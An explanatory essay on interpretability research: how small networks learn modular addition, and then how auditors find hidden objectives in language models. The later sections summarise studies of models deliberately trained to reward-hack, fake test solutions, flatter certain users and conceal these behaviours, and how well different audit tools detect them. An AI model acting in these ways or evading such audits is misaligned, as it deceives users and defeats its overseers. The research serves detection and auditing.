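Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network and found periodic patterns almost everywhere. As one of the input numbers increased, the activity of a typical unit rose and fell at regular intervals. They proposed that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating around it.

Let *k* be a whole number, called the frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The algorithm has three steps:

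1. Convert *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* into cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Combine these using two school identities: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

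A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. If *p* is prime, that happens here only when *c* is the right answer.

Suppose *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The sum is 8, so the answer should be 1. With *k* = 1, *w* is 51.4 degrees. The first step gives −0.90 and 0.43 for the cosine and sine of 3*w*, and −0.22 and −0.97 for those of 5*w*. The second step gives

cos(8*w*) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

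sin(8*w*) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78.

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1 on the circle, so the calculation has wrapped around past 7 without division.

The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds the scores, so the total for each answer *c* is a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over those frequencies. With equal weights, the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7 are as follows.

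| Possible answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but that answer's score is only 0.38 above the next highest. With all three frequencies the lead is 3.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, a single frequency of 1 would give the right answer a lead of about 0.0015.

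The transformer used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five waves explained 95% of the variation in its scores. To test whether the network depended on them, they removed the ten directions in its activity that carried the five sines and five cosines. The test loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. When they instead removed everything except those ten directions, the loss fell to half its original value.

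That last result is unusually good evidence, because an explanation that omitted part of the mechanism would normally make performance worse, as Redwood Research's first account of induction did. Here the omitted part seems to be noise. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas, each using waves of one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

### Following the algorithm back through training

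Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier checkpoints, using two measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in a checkpoint's scores. For the excluded loss, they removed those five and tested the network on its training questions. The removal should barely affect a network that has memorised its answers, while one that relies on the frequencies should do much worse.

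| Passes through the training data | What the measures showed |
|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network memorised the training questions and made no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | It came to rely on the waves for the training questions, while its test loss stayed high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly fell |

The network had already learned most of the algorithm before its test accuracy rose at around 10,000 passes. The memorised answers were still interfering with the algorithm, so test accuracy alone made the discovery look later than it was.

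This is good evidence about training history, but getting it required analysing the finished network first. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Without the final weights, nobody would have known to follow frequency 41 instead of 40. The measures also don't predict when a network will grok, which Nanda and colleagues list as an open problem.

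Barez and colleagues describe a theory of why the change happens. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay, which penalises large weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. If so, memorising should take smaller weights than the general rule when there are few enough examples, and a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if its training continues on a small set. Researchers confirmed this prediction and named the effect "ungrokking". Others have produced or prevented grokking by changing the size of the starting weights, including on non-arithmetic tasks.

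### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues reported broadly similar results for other small transformers, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a modest change to the architecture can lead to a different algorithm. They worked modulo 59 and used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda's group had found.

The clock has to multiply a cosine of *a* by a cosine of *b*. A transformer can do this with attention, because the attention weights depend on one input and multiply information from another. Zhong and colleagues trained a version whose attention weights were fixed and equal, so it could only add the two inputs before passing them to the next layer, and it still learned the task perfectly.

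This network also places the numbers around a circle, but it then finds the point halfway between the two being added. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4, and in each case the halfway point lies on the line that joins 2 and 8. Every possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the network picks the answer whose line is nearest to the point. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

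The later steps need only absolute values, which are easy to build from units that replace negative numbers with zero. The halfway point is at half the angle that the network wants, or exactly opposite. To double an angle *t*, the network can use the fact that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The resulting score is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves closer to the centre. If the numbers are directly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is the centre and gives no information about their sum.

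An analyst can therefore use the scores to tell the algorithms apart, even though both algorithms give the same answers. Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all sum to 1. With *k* = 1, the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for all four pairs, while the pizza algorithm gives it scores of 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they isolated each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in each input's representation. The response should be the same for both inputs in a pizza, which adds them, but generally not in a clock, which multiplies them. On this measure of symmetry, the network with fixed attention scored 99% and the ordinary one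 33%.

The researchers then trained many networks with varying amounts of attention. Those with little attention tended to learn pizzas and those with more tended to learn clocks, with a sharp change between the two. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of attention. The recipe strongly influences which algorithm a network learns, but nobody had calculated the boundary in advance, and it took experiments to find it.

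Some networks fitted neither description. About a third of the one-layer transformers (34%) passed a strict test of whether a network arranges its numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest had other arrangements, such as lines and three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

The pizza network contained a possible vestigial structure too. Besides its three main circles, it had three others, on which numbers almost opposite each other on a main circle were close together. The main circles alone achieved 99.7% accuracy, and the extra ones alone 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles compensated for the pizza's weakness early in training, until weight decay pruned them.

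### Shuffling five cards

Addition on a clock is an example of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. One shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as a single shuffle, but the order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn the same general algorithm for every group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the operations. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. For each possible answer *c*, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when *c* is the right answer. For addition modulo *p*, the matrices are rotations and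 the total is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock is a special case.

They tested this on a network trained to combine shuffles of five cards. The network relied on two of the six representations it could have used. One records only whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, and the other gives each shuffle a 4 × 4 matrix. The scores predicted from these two explained 85% of the variation in the network's actual scores, and replacing the actual scores with the predicted ones reduced the test loss by 70%. The researchers also found the matrix for the combined shuffle in the activity of the middle layer.

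Networks trained from different random seeds learned different representations, and in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share the same circuits. They concluded that studying a single network is not enough to understand how others behave.

Stander and colleagues then disputed the algorithm itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander's team trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. A coset is one of the equal-sized classes into which a group divides. For example, all the shuffles that put the ace in fourth place form a coset.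 If the first shuffle puts the ace in second place and the next moves whatever is in second place to fourth, the combined shuffle belongs to that coset. A network could work out each card's position by checking cases like this, without multiplying matrices.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the network's scores alone. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the diagonal total is the number of cards that *c* puts in the right place, minus one. A coset circuit that gave each candidate one point for every card it places correctly would produce the same scores, apart from the constant. The 4 × 4 matrix also contains exactly the information needed to work out where every card goes, so finding it in the middle layer is consistent with either account. To decide between them, an analyst has to look at how the individual units compute the combined shuffle from *a* and *b*.

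McCracken and colleagues tried to reconcile the accounts by loosening the idea of a coset. Modulo 6, the numbers divide into exact cosets such as {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A prime modulus has no useful cosets of this kind, but each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, and a unit can respond to a group of neighbours in that order. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset.

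For example, when the sum is 3 + 5 modulo 7 and *k* = 1, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2. With *k* = 2 they are 1, 4 and 5, and with *k* = 3 they are 1, 3 and 6. Only 1 is in all three groups. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

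McCracken and colleagues found that this description covered clocks, pizzas and ordinary networks without attention, with one to four layers and many different moduli. They fitted simple combinations of waves to the units' values and replaced the real values with the fitted ones, and accuracy generally held up. When the modulus had exact cosets, as 66 does, the networks tended to learn frequencies that used them.

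The agreement comes partly from describing the networks less specifically. The shared template doesn't specify whether the score for 2 + 6 will be 1 or 0.22, which is what distinguishes a clock from a pizza. The two descriptions are still compatible. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets appear for every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for shuffles, and most groups lie between these two cases.

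### Why training produces waves

None of this explains why a network should learn waves in the first place. There are other ways to add modulo *p*, and memorising the whole table is one of them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, answered the question from the other direction, by working out which weights a particular recipe favours. They made these assumptions:

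- The network has one layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) middle units, *p* is prime, and every number enters as a separate symbol with its own weights.
- Each middle unit adds the weights for its two inputs and squares the result.
- Training uses all *p*² questions.
- The penalty on weights is very small, and takes a special form that cubes the overall size of each unit's weights before adding them up.
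- Training finds the weights with the lowest possible loss.

Under these conditions, an earlier theorem implies that the network will come close to the largest possible margin. The margin is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the question where that lead is smallest. Multiplying every weight by ten would increase the lead without improving the algorithm, so "largest possible" means the largest among networks whose weights have the same total size.

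Let *u*_a and *v*_b be a unit's weights for the two inputs, and *w*_c its weight for each possible answer. (These *w*s are weights, not the angle used earlier.) The unit adds (*u*_a + *v*_b)² × *w*_c to the score of *c*. Morwani and colleagues calculated how much a unit contributes to the right answer's lead, averaged over all questions and all wrong answers. Any list of weights can be written as a mixture of waves, and in those terms the contribution is proportional to

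Σ *û*(*j*) *v̂*(*j*) *ŵ*(−*j*),

where *û*(*j*) is the amount of frequency *j* in the first set of weights, and similarly for the others. The sum leaves out frequency zero. The limit on the size of the weights is a limit on the sum of the squares of these amounts.

A unit therefore contributes most when all its weights follow a wave of a single frequency. If it divides its budget equally between two frequencies, each amount falls by a factor of √2, so each product of three amounts falls by a factor of 2√2. The two products together come to only 71% of what a single frequency would have given.

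A network can have a large average lead but only a small lead over one wrong answer, so the specialists must also combine to keep every wrong answer well behind. Morwani and colleagues proved that the best network needs every frequency. In the table for modulo 7, the three frequencies together give all six wrong answers the same total of −0.5. If any frequency were missing, some wrong answers would score closer to the right answer than others.

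The theory therefore predicts several features of the trained network before anyone inspects its weights. Each unit should have a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2 should appear in at least one unit. The starting points, or phases, of the two input waves should add up to the phase of the output wave. The best margin should be √(2/27) / (√*p* (*p* − 1)). The researchers trained networks that matched their assumptions and found that the margin approached this value and the units were almost perfectly specialised. When they used ordinary units and an ordinary penalty, a typical unit's main frequency accounted for about 90% of the strength of its weights, so the theory was still roughly right.

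They also described a network that answers every question correctly without specialising in this way. Its margin is lower, so training should not produce it. An analyst couldn't have learned this from a trained network, because the alternative isn't there to examine.

Morwani and colleagues extended the proof to other groups and showed that each unit should use a single representation. This supports part of the account that Chughtai and colleagues gave. It doesn't settle their disagreement with Stander and colleagues, because weights that track the position of one card can belong to the same representation as weights that help to multiply matrices.

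### How many waves, and which ones

For *p* = 113, the theory predicts that a network will use all 56 frequencies, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which made the subject famous, used five. For shuffles of five cards, the theory predicts all six representations, but Chughtai's network relied on two. These results don't refute the theory, because neither network met its assumptions. But someone who had only the theory would have greatly overestimated how many frequencies the transformer used.

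McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one middle layer and fixed input symbols do learn roughly *n*/2 frequencies for a modulus of *n*. Networks that can also learn how to represent their inputs, or that have another layer, use only a handful, and that number grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

They could explain why a handful is enough. If a network chooses *m* frequencies at random, the right answer will lead by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

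*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of 113, six frequencies give a lead of 10% with 90% probability. A modulus ten times larger needs only eight. But a network would do better with more frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why the extra layer makes it stop at so few. They think they and earlier researchers may have missed something important about these networks.

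Margin maximisation identifies the best solution but doesn't explain how training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces that process. A unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its current strength and on how well its input and output waves line up. A frequency with a small advantage therefore pulls further ahead, until it is the only one left in the unit. The paper proves this for units that square their input and reports the same pattern in experiments with ordinary units.

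This explains a difference between units that the margin theory does not. The training recipe makes each unit specialise in a frequency, and the unit's starting weights, which come from the random seed, determine which one. In these small networks, someone could examine the starting weights before training and predict which frequency each unit would probably learn.

He, Wang and colleagues also worked out how specialised units work in combination. When a unit squares the sum of two waves, it produces the useful signal cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is again an angle, along with several unwanted ones. Most of the unwanted signals depend on the unit's phase, so they cancel out if the phases are spread evenly around the circle, as they were in the trained networks. The researchers call this majority voting. The squares of the individual waves also give some support to the answers 2*a*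 and 2*b*, which are 6 and 3 for 3 + 5 modulo 7. These get half as much support as the right answer, which still scores highest.

A third result suggests that the algorithm's structure appears before the network generalises. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied ordinary two-layer networks, whose input weights were closer to square waves than to smooth ones. The researchers trained some of them on data with so many wrong labels that the networks never generalised. They read off the phase of each unit's main wave and built a cleaned-up network with the same phases. In one case the original network was right 0.4% of the time and the cleaned-up version 95.8%. Cleaning up checkpoints from before grokking also greatly improved their accuracy.

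The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the waves in their transformer formed before the test accuracy rose. Some of the cleaned-up network's accuracy comes from replacing messy weights with perfect waves. But the phases of those waves came from the trained network, and perfect waves with the wrong phases would give wrong answers. The 0.4% network had therefore learned a good deal that its behaviour didn't show.

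### What each route missed

The theorists started from an earlier finding, as Morwani and colleagues set out to explain waves that Nanda and colleagues had already reported. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a similar objection to the analysis by He, Wang and colleagues, which begins by dividing the weights into waves and so assumes that waves are the right terms for this task. It also points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because a network can add with them. The paper tries to derive the waves from the data instead.

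In this case, people understood the finished network first, so they knew what to look for in the training recipe. By examining weights, they also found the pizza algorithm, the small number of frequencies and the leftover circles, none of which anyone had derived from a recipe. But they couldn't explain any of these features from the weights. They could list the five frequencies but not say why training had produced those five, or why each unit had only one. They also generalised too quickly from the networks they had examined, and found that the clock algorithm was one of several possibilities only after the recipe changed.

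Both methods are much harder to apply to language models. Modular addition is perfectly symmetrical, because if one input goes up by 1, so does the answer, wherever on the circle it starts. This symmetry let Morwani and colleagues treat every question alike, and it is also why waves suit the task. Ordinary text has no comparable symmetry, so there is no obvious set of terms in which to write a language model's weights. Nobody can list all the model's inputs either, or say what the right output is for each.

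Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks. Their own analysis took a lot of manual work on a network trained for a single task, and their two measures apply only to that task. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many small, handcrafted settings, and they expect to accept those failures in exchange for a simple theory of large networks. If they are right, the theory that eventually works for language models may have little in common with the one that explains modular addition.

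## Whether knowing or controlling the training helps an investigator

Researchers can measure whether information about a language model's training helps someone discover a particular fact about the model, even without a theory of how its mechanisms form. One way is to hide something in a model, let investigators look for it, and see which kinds of access help them.

### A hidden objective and four teams

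In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to get high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the scoring, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

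The survey *AI Deception* (2025) divides the techniques for such audits into searching the training data, questioning the model, and examining its weights or activity. A game with four teams can't show how much each technique helps. The teams had different members and different kinds of access, so a team might have succeeded because of the data, the weights or its own skill. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many teams, some with only the training data and others with only the weights. It is hard to find that many human investigators, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

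### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, giving each copy one of 14 unwanted behaviours. For example, one copy gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the answers the tests expect into the code.

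Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

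| What the agent could do | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and make the model continue answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Chat, and make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, and make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without that help, they were no better than chat.

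Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone, partly because misleading results distracted it from questions it would otherwise have asked.

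How hard a model was to investigate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Making the model continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on those trained on conversations. An investigator who knew which kind of training the developers had used would therefore know which tool to try first, but one who didn't know could try several.

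A finished model can also reveal part of its training data. When the agent had the model with the bias towards Anthropic write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent then checked how the model treated these users and identified the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. The agent rarely identified the bias through chat alone, and none of the tools for examining the model's internal activity helped.

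Finding evidence was often easier for the agent than thinking of the right explanation. In the model that fakes programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. A description of the training data could have suggested the right explanation in this case, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test that, since none of their tools gave the agent any training data.

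Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this with another kind of planted behaviour. Checking the training data picked out suspicious examples, while questioning the finished model mostly failed. This is direct evidence that access to training can help, but the comparison favours the data because the experimenters had planted examples that openly showed the behaviour. They also compared checking the data only with questioning the model, not with examining its internals.

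### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Model diffing compares a network before and after further training, so an analyst can ignore most of what the two versions share. In the same way, someone who suspects that a contract has an extra clause can compare it with an earlier draft instead of studying the whole text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this to 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset.) Some of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice. The method needs both versions of the model but not the fine-tuning data, and has three steps:

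1. Run both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five tokens, calculate δ, the average of *h*_after − *h*_before, where *h* is the activity in a middle layer.
3. Interpret δ, either by finding the words that the model associates with it or by adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while it writes.

Adding δ exaggerates what the fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about baking. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about how to make cakes.

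They gave these results to a language-model agent and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. Another language model, which had the answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Identified the broad purpose | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| Differences in activity, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Differences in activity, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

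The agents that could only chat could also question both versions of the model, so the improvement came from comparing the models' internals. The experiment doesn't measure how much access to the earlier version helps by itself.

One model had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on nothing but lists of numbers. The preference is hard to see in those lists, but δ pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions. For this model, an earlier checkpoint was more informative than the fine-tuning data.

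The investigator may not need a checkpoint from immediately before the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison using versions of the models from before they were trained to chat, so δ also included the effects of that much broader training. In tests on five false facts and two kinds of model, the agent did about as well as it had in the original comparison.

This success may depend on how artificial the models are. Every document in a narrow dataset is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss a little by always making words about that subject more likely, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's. Three models then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

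If so, more varied training should leave weaker traces, and it did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much fainter. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The general training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. Mixing in ordinary text also weakened some models' belief in the false facts, but most still learned a good deal that the method could no longer detect.

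An investigator who wants to know what a company's usual training did to a model therefore can't expect a success rate near 91%. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem could make their 56 models easier to investigate than models whose bad behaviour develops by itself.

### What a model owes to an example

Training-data attribution looks for the examples responsible for something a model does. This can mean answering either of two questions, which Biderman and colleagues say researchers often confuse. One is how new models would behave on average if trained without a certain example. The other is how this particular model would have behaved if its own training run had left out that example but had otherwise been the same.

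The cart trained with every lamp straight ahead shows why the difference matters. Whether it later turns towards a lamp on the left depends on its random starting weights. Suppose it does, and an engineer removes one training example and retrains it from new random weights. The new cart has a 50% chance of turning away, and if it does, the engineer might blame the missing example. If the engineer had instead retrained without that example from the original starting weights, the cart would have turned towards the lamp as before, because its turn does not depend on any single example.

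Prediction from the data alone must also fail here. If a turn towards the lamp counts as 1 and a turn away as −1, the average over all seeds is 0, so someone who knows only the data can do no better than predict 0, which is wrong by 1 every time. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this kind of error irreducible, and they remove it by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data.

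Their method gives each training example *i* an importance *e*_i, which is 1 for an example used normally and 0 for one left out. Some measurement of the finished model, *F*, such as its loss on a test question, then depends on all these numbers. The predicted effect of leaving out a set of examples is

change in *F* ≈ −Σ ∂*F*/∂*e*_i,

where the sum covers the examples left out. Each term measures how *F* would respond if training had given example *i* slightly more importance. To calculate it, Ilyas and Engstrom work backwards through every step of training, because a small change at one step affects all the later ones.

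They tested the predictions by removing a random 1% of the data and retraining the model. For a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The method requires that a small change in the data have a well-behaved effect on the result. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, but engineers can often modify them to meet it.

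An investigator also has to repeat the calculation for each new output they want to explain. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method intended to recover the results for many outputs at once, but it still uses gradients taken through the whole training procedure.

Someone who has only the final weights can't do this calculation. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they instead measure how sensitive the finished model is to a given example, by training the model a little further and seeing what changes. This is useful, but it measures the effect the example would have now, which can differ from its effect during the original training. An example that was decisive early in training may have no effect on the finished model, because the model has already learned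 everything it could from that example.

Even a perfect attribution of a network's behaviour to its training data doesn't explain how the network produces that behaviour. An investigator could know exactly which photographs taught a classifier to recognise cats without knowing how its units recognise them.

A dataset can also affect how much models vary from run to run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) look for training examples that greatly change the spread of outcomes across many runs, even when the average changes little. An analyst who had such examples would know which findings about one model were least likely to hold for another trained the same way.

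### Tracing induction heads to repetitive text

Most attribution methods explain a model's output, but Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used one to explain induction heads, the internal parts that help a language model continue repeated sequences. They measured how well a head does this job instead of measuring the model's output as usual, and considered only each training example's effect on that head's weights.

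They studied four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, while the heads were forming. Because Pythia's data, code and random seeds are public, they could repeat this part of training with different examples. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Showing these examples twice made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

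Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, including computer markup, mathematical typesetting code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense, since a head that continues repeated sequences is especially useful on such text. Chen, Luo and Pan then had a language model write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised the heads' scores by about 10% to 16% at the end of the period they studied.

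But the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without these examples, and they kept developing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples for part of the period. The influential examples affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads result from the training data as a whole.

The researchers could find these examples only because they already knew what induction heads do and could measure it. As with modular addition, analysis of finished networks came before the study of origins. In the smallest model, though, examples that strengthened one induction head usually strengthened the others too, and had much less effect on heads of other kinds. If this holds for less familiar components, an analyst could use it to find those that belong together before knowing what they do, but would still have to test the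 grouping with interventions.

### Training networks that are easier to read

An investigator who controls training can change it as well as record it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models.

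The cart with two middle units shows why this might help. Cart A uses four of the eight weights, and cart B uses all of them. If training allows only two non-zero weights before the middle units and two after them, the cart can steer correctly only if each middle unit carries one sensor's reading. The units might still swap roles or carry a multiple of the reading, but can no longer carry mixtures such as brightness and difference. This removes most of the ambiguity that made the original cart hard to interpret.

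Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

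The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In an early layer, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. That value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a list inside another list has two opening brackets and an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. After 20 tokens the average is only 0.1, and the model wrongly closes just one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would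 cause this mistake, and the complete model did make it. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

This is better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the explanation predicted a failure that the researchers had not used to find it. But they examined only three tasks in this detail, chosen because the tasks looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also accept that freezing units at their average activity is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

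*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But explaining individual weights does not yet explain what the model does with them.

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. In a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train leading models this way.

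The researchers have therefore begun to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, along with simple translations between the two models' activity at each layer. An analyst can then change an understandable unit in the sparse model, translate the change and apply it to the dense one. In one test, changing the unit for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A test on a different task had a smaller effect. The researchers have to build a second network to explain the first, but they don't need to know the first network's training history.

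The sparse models show that the training method can make a mechanism much easier to find, but they don't show that an analyst has to know the method. Anyone who opened the file of weights would see that nearly all of them are zero, and Gao and colleagues explain how the model chooses a quotation mark without mentioning training.
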